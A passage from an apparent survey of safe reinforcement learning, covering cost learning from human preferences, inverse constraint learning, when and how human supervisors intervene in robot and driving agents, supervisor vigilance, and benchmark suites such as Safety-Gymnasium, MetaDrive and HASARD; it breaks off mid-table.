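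Suppose nine of a policy's episodes cost 10 each and one costs 150, with a limit of 20. The average is 24, so the policy is unsafe. The model might learn a cost of −1 for each of the nine safe episodes and +3 for the bad one. These costs rank the bad episode below the others and classify every episode correctly, but their average is −0.6, below the learned limit of 0. An algorithm that relies on this model will therefore treat the policy as safe. The bad episode's learned cost would have to exceed 9 to bring the average above 0, but once the model classifies an episode as unsafe with high confidence, further training hardly changes that episode's learned cost.

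#### A dead zone above the limit

Li and colleagues' method, Preference-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning (PbCRL), requires unsafe episodes to lie clearly above the limit. For each labelled episode, it minimises

−log σ(−C) if the episode is safe

−log σ(C − δ) if it is unsafe

The algorithm tries to keep unsafe episodes out of the range from 0 to δ, called the "dead zone". Setting δ = 0 gives the standard model. In the example, the bad episode has a learned cost of 3, so the upward push has strength 1 − σ(3) ≈ 0.05 with the standard loss and 1 − σ(3 − 1) ≈ 0.12 with δ = 1.

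The researchers prove that, from the same starting point and with the same learning rate, the dead zone gives every unsafe episode a higher cost at each step of training. This moves the average cost in the right direction but does not recover the true costs. An episode with a cost of 21 and one with a cost of 150 both count as unsafe, and the loss pushes both up equally when their learned costs are the same. δ therefore has to be about right. During policy training, PbCRL adjusts it so that the predicted share of unsafe episodes matches the share that evaluators report.

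PbCRL also adds a term to the cost model's training objective that favors clearly different costs for different episodes, because nearly identical costs give the policy little guidance on what to change. In the Goal task, removing this term lowered the final reward from 23.4 to 20.7, while the final cost stayed about the same.

The next table shows the average true cost per episode for policies trained with each method, with the reward in brackets.

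| Task and limit | True cost known | PbCRL | Standard Bradley-Terry | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 20.7 (23.5) | 18.5 (23.4) | 27.0 (24.3) | 8.2 (5.8) |
| Push, 35 | 36.2 (4.8) | 34.9 (3.2) | 41.9 (4.1) | 20.1 (1.1) |
| Button, 40 | 38.3 (9.0) | 37.5 (8.7) | 50.8 (9.0) | 4.3 (−2.0) |
| Humanoid, 5 | 5.0 (5,876) | 4.9 (5,247) | 5.9 (5,948) | 4.1 (4,816) |
| Walker2d, 5 | 4.9 (3,057) | 4.6 (2,659) | 4.9 (2,807) | 3.7 (2,415) |

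PbCRL stayed within the limit on average in all five tasks, while the standard model exceeded it in four. On Walker2d the standard model also met the limit and earned more reward, so the underestimation does not occur in every task. RLSF was far too cautious in Goal, Push and Button. Li and colleagues attribute this to labels that covered whole episodes, which Chirra and colleagues had avoided in Goal and Push for the same reason. The comparison shows that PbCRL works better with coarse feedback, but not how the methods would rank if RLSF had labels for every step.

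The long-tail explanation has some support. In Goal, Push and Button, PbCRL learned a cost distribution much closer to the true one than the standard model did. In one driving task, however, the two models' distances from the true distribution were almost the same (5.9 and 6.0) and only the standard model broke the limit, so something besides the shape of the distribution must have mattered there.

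The PbCRL experiments also relied on information that a real project would lack. A program used the true cost to answer 20,000 questions. The episodes in 18,000 of those questions came from an agent trained with PPO-Lagrangian, which itself needs a cost function. When the researchers made 30 percent of the answers wrong, PbCRL's learned costs in the Goal task were no closer to the true costs than those of the standard model.

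All of these methods constrain an expected total cost, so the limit of 20 in the Goal task permits an average of 20 collisions per episode. A limit of zero would produce a state-wise constraint only if costs were never negative. The learned costs can be negative, so even with that limit, a long stretch of careful driving can offset a crash.

### Safety that a crowd agrees on

The comparisons so far concern only safety. In practice, one person may prefer a recording because the robot moved fast and another because it moved slowly, though both would reject one in which it hit somebody. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) try to extract the preferences such people share without knowing what each person wanted.

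Lin and Brown assume that each person judges a recording by a personal reward minus a shared penalty K for every unsafe step. If the personal reward is between −1 and 1 per step, two recordings of 50 steps can differ by at most 100 in personal reward. With K above 100, everyone therefore prefers any safe recording to any unsafe one. Lin and Brown prove that a single reward model trained on unlimited comparisons from these people will also rank every safe recording above every unsafe one.

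This learned reward contains the evaluators' personal goals as well as a safety penalty, so adding it to the reward for a new task can encourage the wrong behavior. If one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the model's ranking becomes identical to that group's. For example, if most evaluators preferred slow running, a robot that should run fast gets a bonus for running slowly. Giving the learned reward less weight reduces this bonus but also weakens the safety penalty.

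Lin and Brown therefore combine behaviours instead of rewards. A neural network sorts the evaluators' sets of answers by the goals they seem to express, and the algorithm learns a policy for each kind of goal. All these policies should be safe, because all the evaluators wanted safety. For a new task, a higher-level policy trained only on the task reward decides which of these policies acts at each step.

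Across six simulated tasks, two versions of this method had 2 to 3 percent of the safety cost of an agent that pursued only the task, and 92 to 93 percent of the reward of a method that knew the true safety penalty. Adding the rewards with equal weights instead gave 5 percent of the cost and 82 percent of the reward. When one group contributed ten times as many comparisons as the others, the new method's results hardly changed, but the results from adding the rewards got clearly worse.

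An agent trained on comparisons about safety alone did better still, incurring 1 percent of the cost of the method that knew the penalty and earning slightly more reward. Asking people about safety separately is therefore preferable where possible. Errors in the answers are a particular concern with the crowd method. Flipping some of the simulated answers reduced safety but left task performance much the same, so an operator who monitored only task performance would not notice the decline.

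### Helpful and harmless language models

In Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, people compare two language-model answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also mark harmful answers. The algorithm learns a reward from the first comparison and a cost from the second, then maximises the reward while limiting the expected cost. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) criticises limiting the average cost, because two harmless answers with a cost of −3 can offset a harmful one with a cost of 5. In its experiments, about a third of the answers per batch were still unsafe at the end of training with Safe RLHF. Replacing each negative cost with zero, so that harmless answers could not offset harmful ones, reduced this to a few answers per batch. Other successors still limit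 the average cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a probabilistic guarantee that the trained model satisfies the constraint, while *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier λ with a fixed penalty and argues that a limit on every single answer would make training brittle. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* avoids learning reward and cost models, whose errors can misdirect training, and proves that its algorithms converge.

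### What experts avoid although it would pay

Constraints can also be learned from demonstrations, without anyone labelling or comparing behaviour. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that an expert avoided even though it would have earned more reward, such as crossing the shorter bridge with the lion on it in the first section's example, and infers that a constraint forbids it. The method has to take reward into account because an expert may also avoid a route just for being slow.

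The algorithm alternates between two steps. It trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the constraints found so far. Then it looks for the cost function that best separates this policy from the expert, by maximising

cost of the learned policy − cost of the expert's behaviour

States that the learned policy visits but the expert avoids therefore get a high cost. The next policy has to avoid them, and the process repeats until the policy behaves like the expert.

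#### Several constraints fit the same route

Suppose the direct route to a goal crosses squares A, B and C and takes three minutes, but the expert takes a five-minute detour. Forbidding any one of the squares, any two or all three would explain the detour, so seven different constraints fit the demonstration.

According to *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), inverse constrained reinforcement learning looks for the smallest set of constraints that makes the demonstrations most likely. Searching every combination is intractable, so algorithms can add constraints greedily. In the example, preferring the smallest set rules out four of the seven sets but leaves a choice between A, B and C. If only B is dangerous and the algorithm picks A, an agent that enters from the side may drive through B. RLSF tends to err on the side of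 caution, whereas a preference for few constraints tends to permit too much.

More varied demonstrations help, because if the expert crosses A on the way to a different goal, A must be safe. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses a version of the method that looks for one constraint shared by several tasks with different rewards.

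The inference also fails if the expert had another reason for the detour, such as a better view. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that existing work assumes a single type of expert whose reward is fully known. Its method groups demonstrations by the experts' apparent preferences, learns a reward for each group, and attributes to the constraint only what all groups share. This resembles Lin and Brown's approach to comparisons.

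#### A test without unsafe data

Most of these algorithms let the agent try other routes to find out whether they would have given more reward, and this can mean breaking the constraint many times. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) test the alternatives in a learned model instead, in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. Their method, CF-KKT, first learns from the demonstrations how actions change the state. It then takes a short segment of a demonstration, varies the expert's actions at random and simulates the result, including an estimate of the reward that could still follow. If a variation gets more reward than the original, the method treats it as a violation.

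If the expert is optimal and the simulation is exact, no variation can earn more reward than the expert without breaking a rule. A variation that does earn more must therefore contain a forbidden step, but the comparison doesn't identify which one. CF-KKT raises the average cost of all the steps in the variation, so it can also raise the cost of harmless steps, much as RLSF does.

If an expert demonstrator could have gained reward by moving slightly to one side but did not, the edge of the forbidden region probably lies there. CF-KKT applies this idea in training through a simplified form of the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, the standard mathematical test for a constrained optimum.

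The researchers compared CF-KKT with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from recorded data but needs additional recordings that may contain violations. In four simulated mazes, they scored how well each method's learned map of forbidden areas matched the true map. The score was the area marked as forbidden on both maps divided by the area marked on either, so a perfect match would score 1. CF-KKT averaged 0.71 and ICSDICE 0.43. The researchers then planned routes with each learned map. The table shows the share of time steps spent in forbidden areas.

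| Maze | True map | CF-KKT | ICSDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 1.8% | 4.2% | 17.4% |
| Wide | 3.2% | 8.5% | 20.0% |
| Disk | 0% | 8.0% | 14.0% |
| Zigzag | 6.0% | 9.3% | 20.9% |

Some violations occurred even with the true map, because the controller cut corners while following the planned route. CF-KKT still did better than ICSDICE in every maze and had fewer violations on five simulated robots. For example, on a four-legged robot that had to stay out of part of its track, it averaged 15 violating steps out of 1,000, compared with 82 for ICSDICE. This is a large improvement using only safe data, but an agent that breaks a constraint on 8 percent of steps in a simple maze does not yet satisfy it state-wise in any useful sense.

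Constraints are much easier to learn when their form is known. Zhang and colleagues specified in a related method that the forbidden region lay behind a straight line, so only the line's position had to be learned, and one demonstration per task was enough. The method placed the line at −2.98 for a running robot, where the true value was −3. For a four-legged robot, it placed the line at −2.05 instead of −3, an error of almost a metre but on the safe side.

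### Constraints in ordinary language

A person who can describe a danger may not need to label or demonstrate it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) uses one language model to condense a written rule and another to compare it with a text description of each step, and assigns a cost of 1 if the step seems to break the rule. Some rules depend on what happened earlier, so *From Text to Trajectory* (2024) trains a model to match whole trajectories with the rules they violate and then assigns the cost to individual steps. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tested whether such descriptions can give early warning, using CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text, to compare camera images with sentences such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". With CLIP,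 the share of episodes with more than four times the permitted cost fell from 31.6 to 19.4 percent in the hardest of three driving settings but rose from 14.0 to 32.7 percent in the easiest. The improvement in the hardest setting may partly reflect less active driving, since 29 percent of the episodes there had no cost and very little reward, compared with 5 percent without CLIP. In a separate racing task, the scores did not rise in the 40 steps before a collision, and the danger score had almost no effect on the weight that the algorithm gave to safety.

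## When should the human be asked, and what happens when the human is late or wrong?

The danger scores in the racing task did not rise before a collision, so a supervisor relying on them would have had no warning. How much this matters depends on who decides when the human acts. In a human-gated system, such as HG-DAgger or HACO, a person watches the agent constantly and takes over when necessary. In a system-gated one, the person can do something else until the agent requests help, but the agent has to detect when it is in danger.

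### A budget of calls

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, measure the burden on the human in each episode as

number of interventions × (steps lost in switching control + steps of human control per intervention)

Their algorithm calls the human if a state is novel or risky. It measures novelty by the disagreement between several copies of the policy, much like HG-DAgger's "doubt". To measure risk, it learns to estimate the discounted probability that the robot will complete the task, and subtracts this from 1. A novelty check alone would miss familiar states that require great precision, such as the moment when a ring must fit over a peg. The risk estimate is reliable only near states in the training data, so the novelty check is needed for states far from that data.

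The supervisor sets a budget, for example 1 percent of steps. Each threshold is then set so that 1 percent of the states visited so far exceed it. The human keeps control until the robot's proposed action is close to the human's and the estimated risk is below its median. The standard for returning control to the robot is stricter than the standard for calling the human, so control doesn't keep switching back and forth.

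In simulation, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. The policy trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded without help in 73 of 100 trials, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger. A version of ThriftyDAgger that used only one of its two criteria succeeded in 49.

ThriftyDAgger needed 0.88 interventions per successful training episode, compared with 1.49 for HG-DAgger, but the human controlled the arm for 44 steps instead of 20. By the formula above, ThriftyDAgger is less of a burden only if each switch burdens the human more than about 38 steps of control would. However, the formula leaves out the effort of watching the robot, which is the main effort a system-gated method saves.

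This benefit is clearer in a study where ten people each supervised three simulated robots. With HG-DAgger they had to watch all three robots, while with ThriftyDAgger they played a card-matching game between requests for help. The robots completed 9.2 tasks per session with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger, and people intervened 7.9 times instead of 10.6.

"Risk" here means the estimated chance of failing at the task, so a robot that is likely to succeed but may hit someone on the way has a low risk score. A safety critic could replace this estimate, but the budget could still be too small. If 5 percent of the visited states are dangerous, two thresholds that each flag 1 percent can't flag them all.

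### Learning when a human would step in

In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) train the trigger to imitate the human's decisions. An expert supervises the first two episodes in the usual way. The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) then learns a score for each state and action. The expert's action gets −1, and the agent's action gets +1 if it differs from the expert's by more than a set amount. As in PVP, a reward-free update spreads these scores to earlier steps, so the agent can ask for help before it makes the mistake. It asks when its proposed action scores above the 95th percentile for the states it has visited.

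The table shows results from the MetaDrive simulator. Ensemble-DAgger, an older method, calls the expert whenever several copies of the policy disagree.

| Method | Who decides | Steps under expert control | Total steps | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | expert | 900 | 2,000 | 0.61 |
| PVP | expert | 400 | 2,000 | 0.62 |
| Ensemble-DAgger | agent | 2,000 | 3,600 | 0.60 |
| ThriftyDAgger | agent | 2,000 | 9,500 | 0.58 |
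| AIM | agent | 1,900 | 7,700 | 0.82 |

AIM's success rate came close to the expert's 0.84. The comparison allowed each method 2,000 steps of expert effort, counting every step the expert watched for the human-gated methods but only the steps under expert control for the others. AIM's agent could therefore drive almost four times as far as HG-DAgger's on the same budget. Nobody was watching during most of the additional steps, which is harmless only in a simulator.

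The experts in this study were neural networks that took over instantly and were assumed to act correctly. A person called away from another task would first have to work out what was happening. Cai and colleagues list the lack of experiments with real people as a limitation.

### Automated helpers before the human

In robot manipulation, software can handle many of the interventions that a human would otherwise make. *UniIntervene* (2026) estimates how close the robot is to completing its task and intervenes when this estimate has not risen for a while. When it does, a recovery policy steers the robot towards a promising state from an earlier intervention. Brief dips do not trigger an intervention, because the estimate often dips when the robot adjusts its grip. On five real-world tasks, humans controlled 14.6 percent of steps, compared with 34.3 percent under HIL-SERL, and the success rate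 was 88 percent, compared with 81 percent.

Its successor, *UniIntervene++*, trains a scheduler that repeatedly chooses between the robot's policy and two helpers. One helper steers the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and the other runs a programmed sequence of movements, such as opening the gripper and trying a grasp again. The scheduler's reward is the task reward minus penalties for using a helper and for taking a long time. It might still keep choosing a reliable helper after the policy has become good enough, so the system regularly runs the policy alone for a trial period. These periods get longer when the policy does well and shorter when it strays or a safety stop occurs.

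| Method | Success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| AutoSERL | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

With UniIntervene++, the helpers and the human together still controlled 56 percent of the steps, so most of the reduction in human effort came from automating the help. Somebody has to program that help for each task. Without the programmed helper, success fell to zero on both tasks where the researchers tested removing it.

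The saving also depends on how readily the operator steps in. On the whiteboard-wiping task, HIL-SERL's operator controlled 30.5 percent of steps in the first study and 63.1 percent in the second, although both studies used the same type of robot arm.

UniIntervene responds to a lack of progress, and the scheduler in UniIntervene++ has no safety cost in its reward, so neither system is primarily a danger detector. The human took over mostly early in training, when the untrained policy entered unsafe states. In an hour of training, 0.8 percent of the steps amounts to less than half a minute, but the operator has to be ready to act for the whole hour.

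### Dangers the system has not seen

A missed call is more dangerous in a system-gated method because the human may not be watching. In one MetaDrive example, the car in front suddenly turned right. Ensemble-DAgger relies on disagreement between copies of the policy, but the copies still agreed, so it gave no warning. They had all learned from the same expert and could all be wrong in the same way. AIM's score did rise, but AIM learns from past takeovers, so it has little basis for recognising a hazard unlike those that led to them.

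A more sensitive detector raises more false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100,000 steps are dangerous, and a detector catches 9 of them but also raises an alarm on 1 percent of the safe steps. It raises about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is justified.

Detectors can also seem better than they are. If a robot usually drops things near the end of a task, elapsed time alone could predict many failures. *EgoOddball* (2026), an audit of warnings from camera images, therefore argues that a visual monitor must predict failures better than the task, the elapsed time and the robot's own states and actions do. The warning time should count only from when the alert arrives. The audited system slightly improved prediction, but the audit did not confirm that it gives useful warning when a failure begins.

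Automated supervisors can cause failures too. In *Body and Soul* (2026), the AI model Astra supervised a robot policy and rescued 37 of the 85 runs the policy had failed alone. But the robot failed 11 tasks it had completed without supervision, and Astra had intervened in all 11. In three of them, a corrective grasp missed and the takeover tool then kept the gripper closed, which ruled out a second attempt.

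### One second late

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards an obstacle 40 metres away. A supervisor who brakes at once, at 8 m/s², stops the car after 25 metres. If the supervisor brakes one second late, the car travels 20 metres before it starts to slow and hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. To stop in time with that delay, the supervisor has to decide to brake while the obstacle is at least 45 metres away.

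Shorter delays matter as well. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) uses a predicted collision to decide when an expert should take over a car in the CARLA simulator. Where a feasible correction existed, delaying the takeover by 0.3 seconds raised the collision rate from 11.1 to 28.0 percent. Taking over earlier than the default brought no clear improvement.

A delay also makes it hard to tell which action was at fault. Suppose an agent that makes ten decisions per second accelerates towards a lorry, and the human decides to intervene. The agent begins to brake 0.7 seconds later, and the human's foot reaches the pedal 0.3 seconds after that. A fixed penalty at the moment of takeover then punishes the braking instead of the acceleration.

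HACO's cosine penalty largely avoids this problem, as explained earlier. When Li and colleagues trained a car with a fixed penalty of 1 instead, it never left its starting point and had a success rate of 0.00, compared with 0.83 for the full method. It also had fewer violations (0.42 per episode instead of 0.79), so it would have looked like the better driver if judged by violations alone. The researchers ran this variant only once, but the car's behaviour fits the explanation that when good and bad actions are both punished, the safest choice is to do nothing that could lead to a takeover.

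### How often should the human step in?

HACO's success rate also fell, from 0.83 to 0.40, when the supervisor switched from frequent, short takeovers to rare, long ones. Violations rose only from 0.79 to 0.87 per episode. HACO applies its penalty at the start of each takeover, so rare takeovers give it fewer penalties to learn from. The test changed frequency and length together, so it doesn't show which mattered, and the infrequent style had only one run.

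Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, give nearly the opposite advice for robot arms. They found that a robot whose operator corrects every small mistake comes to rely on help. In their written procedure, operators complete the task themselves in the first three to five episodes. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, operators let the episode run out. They intervene early only after the robot has gone wrong twice in the same place, and give a full demonstration after five failures in a row. Zhao and colleagues admit that operators can't follow this procedure strictly.

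The two recommendations suit different settings. HACO's agent receives no reward, so it depends on the human for information about what is good. Zhao and colleagues' robots receive a task reward and can learn from their own failures. Their arms also move within fixed limits, so letting a bad episode finish is usually safe, though it would not be in traffic.

### Do supervisors stay alert?

People who supervise a reliable system rarely have anything to do. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* calls the result the "out-of-the-loop" problem. Passive supervisors get worse at predicting what the system will do, and when it fails, they may struggle to find the cause and choose the right response.

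In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, 22 people took repeated drives in a partially automated car that worked reliably until it failed at the end of the last drive. Nineteen intervened only after the car had passed a speed limit sign too fast. Eight of these came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and two of the 22 drivers hit the obstacle. The sample is small and covers a single failure, but a supervisor is there to handle this kind of event.

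Boredom may contribute. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving* surveyed safety operators in driverless taxis and found that 43.8 percent felt bored and tired after an hour. But *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* found no effect of fatigue on how well people resumed manual control. It did find that, with more extensive automation, people with a higher workload were less accurate, which could be a problem for system-gated methods if the human is busy with another job when called.

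Drivers of automated cars become worse at detecting critical events over time, even in realistic conditions. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* therefore rejects artificial laboratory tasks as a full explanation for the decline in vigilance, although some researchers suspect that they cause it.

A supervisor's attention also depends on what the system has done recently. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that people supervising AI coding agents were more likely to notice a hidden defect right after a visible failure, but a single correct result in between reduced this advantage. If the same is true of robots, supervisors will be least attentive to the agents that fail most rarely. Catastrophic examples are also hardest to collect from these agents, as the calculation for Pong showed.

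Alerts might help human supervisors. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), 20 people supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored outdoors, with no alerts, alerts at a fixed threshold, or alerts from a learned policy. Each session lasted ten minutes, too short to test whether alerts still work on someone who has been watching for hours.

### Learning from late corrections

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, measured how much late interventions harm learning. They used HG-DAgger to train a simulated humanoid on three equally large sets of corrections from an artificial expert, each with a different range of delays. With the longest delays, episodes ended early about three times as often as with the shortest, and the reward was 3,343 instead of 4,165. RIFT's lander had coped with stops that came 64 steps late, but it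 trained for millions of steps and only had to learn which actions to avoid, whereas HG-DAgger imitates the late corrections themselves.

Their remedy, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), asks the human afterwards how late each intervention was:

| Level | Situation when the human took over |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent had made a minor mistake |
| 2 | A crash was likely within ten steps, or the agent had made another significant mistake |
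| 3 | Only immediate action could prevent failure |
| 4 | The agent had crashed, or the human could not prevent it |

LfDI then learns a cost function by comparing 30-step stretches of driving. If one stretch led to an intervention at level 3 and another, supervised at level 3 or below, led to none, the first should have the higher total cost. Comparing whole stretches lets the algorithm infer which steps led to the intervention. A second training term adds random errors to the human's actions and trains the cost function to output the size of each error. The policy imitates the human during takeovers and minimises the learned cost everywhere, including in the steps before an intervention.

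Human experts supervised the agents in three simulated driving tasks. They often intervened late without meaning to, because they missed the moment to step in or waited to see if the car would recover. The table shows the share of test episodes that ended with the car in a collision, off the road, or on the wrong side of it.

| Task | HG-DAgger | LfDI |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| Roundabout | 0.36 | 0.24 |
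| Left turn at a junction | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The improvement on the motorway is large, but it took more than 2,200 interventions, and the car still failed in a third of the episodes. With less accurate delay labels, the failure rate rose to 58%. An older method, which treats only the last few steps before an intervention as bad, failed in every motorway episode. Zhu and colleagues explain that it learned to rate the earlier mistakes as acceptable.

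### Learning from inconsistent corrections

SiLRI, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, deals with poor corrections instead of late ones. It estimates the human's average action in each state and how much the human's actions vary there. The policy must stay close to the average where people act consistently, and may follow the task reward where they don't. In the implementation, the limit is

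squared distance from the human's average action ≤ 6σ + 0.1

where σ is the standard deviation of the human's actions and 6 is the number of action components. With σ = 0.02 the limit is 0.22, and with σ = 0.3 it is 1.9. As in FAC, a separate multiplier λ(s) enforces the limit in each state. This is a state-wise constraint on imitation, however, and places no limit on the cost of a step.

In one task, a real robot arm had to hang a decorative knot on a hook. The operators found this difficult, and HG-DAgger's success rate fell to 40 percent as poor corrections accumulated, while SiLRI reached a stable 100 percent after an hour. When the researchers moved the knot just before the robot picked it up, SiLRI's success rate dropped to 53 percent.

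Zhao and colleagues also compared two operators on a task where the robot pushed a T-shaped block. The skilled operator needed 99 steps on average and the unskilled one 125. SiLRI succeeded about 74 percent of the time towards the end of training. HG-DAgger averaged 63 percent, but the lower end of its confidence interval was 40 percent. The operators supervised separate training runs, so the experiment doesn't show how often they would have disagreed about the same situation.

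A supervisor's corrections can be consistent and still wrong. If a supervisor always brakes one second late, the corrections vary little, so SiLRI keeps the policy close to them. LfDI can detect this habit only if the supervisor reports the delay accurately.

Supervisors may also disagree. *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* (Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2023) points out that safe robot learning often overlooks wrong safety signals from people, and that a robot may have to balance the values of several people. If half the supervisors steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, their average action is to drive straight at it. Because the actions vary so much, SiLRI's limit would be loose enough to permit either turn, but also driving straight on. The agent would have to learn from the task reward not to drive straight, and it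 might have to collide with the obstacle first.

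## Which benchmarks are used, and what do they measure?

Researchers usually compare algorithms on a benchmark suite, a collection of simulated tasks with fixed rules for reward and cost. A cost of 25 can mean 25 steps in a danger zone in one suite and a weighted sum of scheduling errors in another. Most published tests involve no people, so they rarely include supervisors who steer in opposite directions around the same obstacle.

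### One task in detail

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark suite now most widely used for safe control of simulated robots. In one of its simplest tasks, SafetyPointGoal1, a small robot called Point tries to drive across a flat floor to a goal without entering any hazards.

At each step, the agent chooses two numbers between −1 and 1, one for the force that drives the robot forwards or backwards and one for turning. It receives 12 measurements of the robot's own motion and orientation, plus 48 readings from a simulated lidar (a distance sensor). In each of 16 directions, the lidar separately measures how near the goal, the hazards and a fragile object called a vase are.

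The goal is a circle on the floor. The reward at each step is how much closer the robot has moved to the goal, plus 1 on arrival. The goal then moves to a random new place, and the robot continues until the episode ends after 1,000 steps.

The eight hazards are also circles on the floor. Each step the robot takes inside one adds 1 to its cost, so crossing a hazard in 12 steps adds 12. Hazards don't slow or damage the robot. The vase adds no cost at this level. The second level has ten hazards and ten vases, and disturbing a vase also adds to the cost.

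The usual limit is an average total cost of 25 per episode, which lets the robot spend 2.5 percent of its steps in hazards. The table shows results for five of the algorithms Ji and colleagues tested.

| Algorithm | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 26.3 | 48.2 |
| CPO | 20.5 | 27.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 19.0 | 22.9 |
| PCPO, a variant of CPO | 18.8 | 20.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 12.5 | 37.6 |

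An agent that ignores the hazards spends about 48 steps per episode in them, so an algorithm only has to halve that number to meet the limit and count as safe. TRPO-Lagrangian earned the most reward within the limit, but its agent spent about 23 steps per episode in hazards. Under a state-wise constraint with a limit of zero, each of those steps would be a violation. To test such a constraint, researchers have to lower the limit to zero, as He and colleagues did, or count the unsafe steps.

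The second level is much harder. On the same kind of task, a simulated car's best reward within the limit was 18.5 on the first level and 3.3 on the second. Without a constraint, the car earned about 32 on both.

### What changed from Safety Gym

OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019 with three robots (Point, Car and the four-legged Doggo) and three tasks (reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box). It relied on mujoco-py, a Python interface to the physics simulator MuJoCo. Support for mujoco-py ended after 2021, so Ji and colleagues rebuilt the suite to use MuJoCo directly. Their version replaces Safety Gym for new work.

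Safety-Gymnasium stops the Point and Car robots from oscillating and adds a racing car and a four-legged "ant". New tasks include running under a speed limit, circling between boundaries and throwing a ball between two robotic hands. In one version of the throwing task, a step has a cost of 1 if a certain joint of the forefinger bends more than 10 degrees either way. Some tasks provide camera images instead of lidar. *SafeDreamer* (2023), which trains agents with world models, used five Safety-Gymnasium tasks with views to the front and rear.

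The constraints in the speed-limit tasks are easier to satisfy than those in the navigation tasks. On the speed-limit tasks, PPO-Lagrangian had 98 percent lower costs than PPO but earned 45 percent less reward. Ji and colleagues write that every safe algorithm met the cost limit on these tasks, but their detailed results show four exceptions among 48 combinations of task and algorithm. The highest cost among these was 59.9, for TRPO-Lagrangian on the humanoid task.

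Safety Gym's original comparison also included the average cost per step over all of training. Safety-Gymnasium's main results cover only finished policies, although a chart shows how often the cost was far above or below the limit during training.

Two other early suites are still useful. AI Safety Gridworlds (2017) is used to test algorithms that keep a table of values for every state, according to the survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022). *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) lets algorithms query the equations of motion and lets researchers add repeatable disturbances, so it is suitable for testing barrier functions and other filters that need a model.

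### Suites with state-wise methods

GUARD, which Weiye Zhao and colleagues released in 2023, extends Safety Gym with more kinds of robot, including drones, walkers and robot arms. It includes implementations of state-wise methods such as the safety layer, the Unrolling Safety Layer and FAC. Zhao and colleagues also developed SCPO and ASCPO, which had the lowest costs on most tasks in the comparisons described earlier. In those tests, the cost of a hazard was the robot's depth inside it, so a robot that grazed the edge incurred a far lower cost than the 1 per step that Safety-Gymnasium assigns. The tests measured the reward and total cost of an episode and the average cost per step over all of training.

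SafeRL-Kit, which Linrui Zhang and colleagues presented in 2022, is a library of algorithms for safe driving. It focuses on problems where the aim is zero constraint violations and includes the safety layer, Recovery RL and FAC. All its algorithms are off-policy, so they can reuse old driving logs. The library has no simulated environment of its own, and its tests include driving in MetaDrive, the simulator that most of the takeover studies in this report used.

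### MetaDrive and unfamiliar roads

MetaDrive assembles roads from blocks such as straights, bends, junctions and roundabouts. Researchers can train an agent on one set of generated roads and test it on another, so a good test score shows that the agent can drive on roads it hasn't seen. In Safety-Gymnasium, the positions of goals and hazards vary, but the robot always moves on the same kind of floor.

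The agent is rewarded mainly for progress along the route. In the safety tasks, each collision with a vehicle or an obstacle, such as a traffic cone, adds 1 to the cost. Studies usually report the share of test drives that reach the destination and the number of violations per drive. The best finished policies in the studies described earlier reached the destination in about 85 percent of drives but averaged 0.7 to 0.9 violations per drive.

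MetaDrive also has a built-in takeover mode that lets a person watch the agent drive and take control with a keyboard, gamepad or steering wheel.

### Learning from what the agent sees

A Safety-Gymnasium robot with lidar receives separate readings for hazards and goals, so it doesn't have to tell them apart. In *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), the agent sees only first-person images from the video game Doom. The benchmark has six tasks with three levels of difficulty, and an episode lasts up to a minute of game time. The budget for the total cost is about 50 in three tasks and 5 in the others.

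The next table compares PPOPID, the most reliable of the six algorithms tested, with a human player on the hardest level. PPOPID is a Lagrangian method that adjusts its penalty weight more smoothly than PPO-Lagrangian. Costs are in brackets.

| Task | What adds to the cost | PPOPID | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect weapons | Carrying too much | 2.8 (34) | 9.0 (31) |
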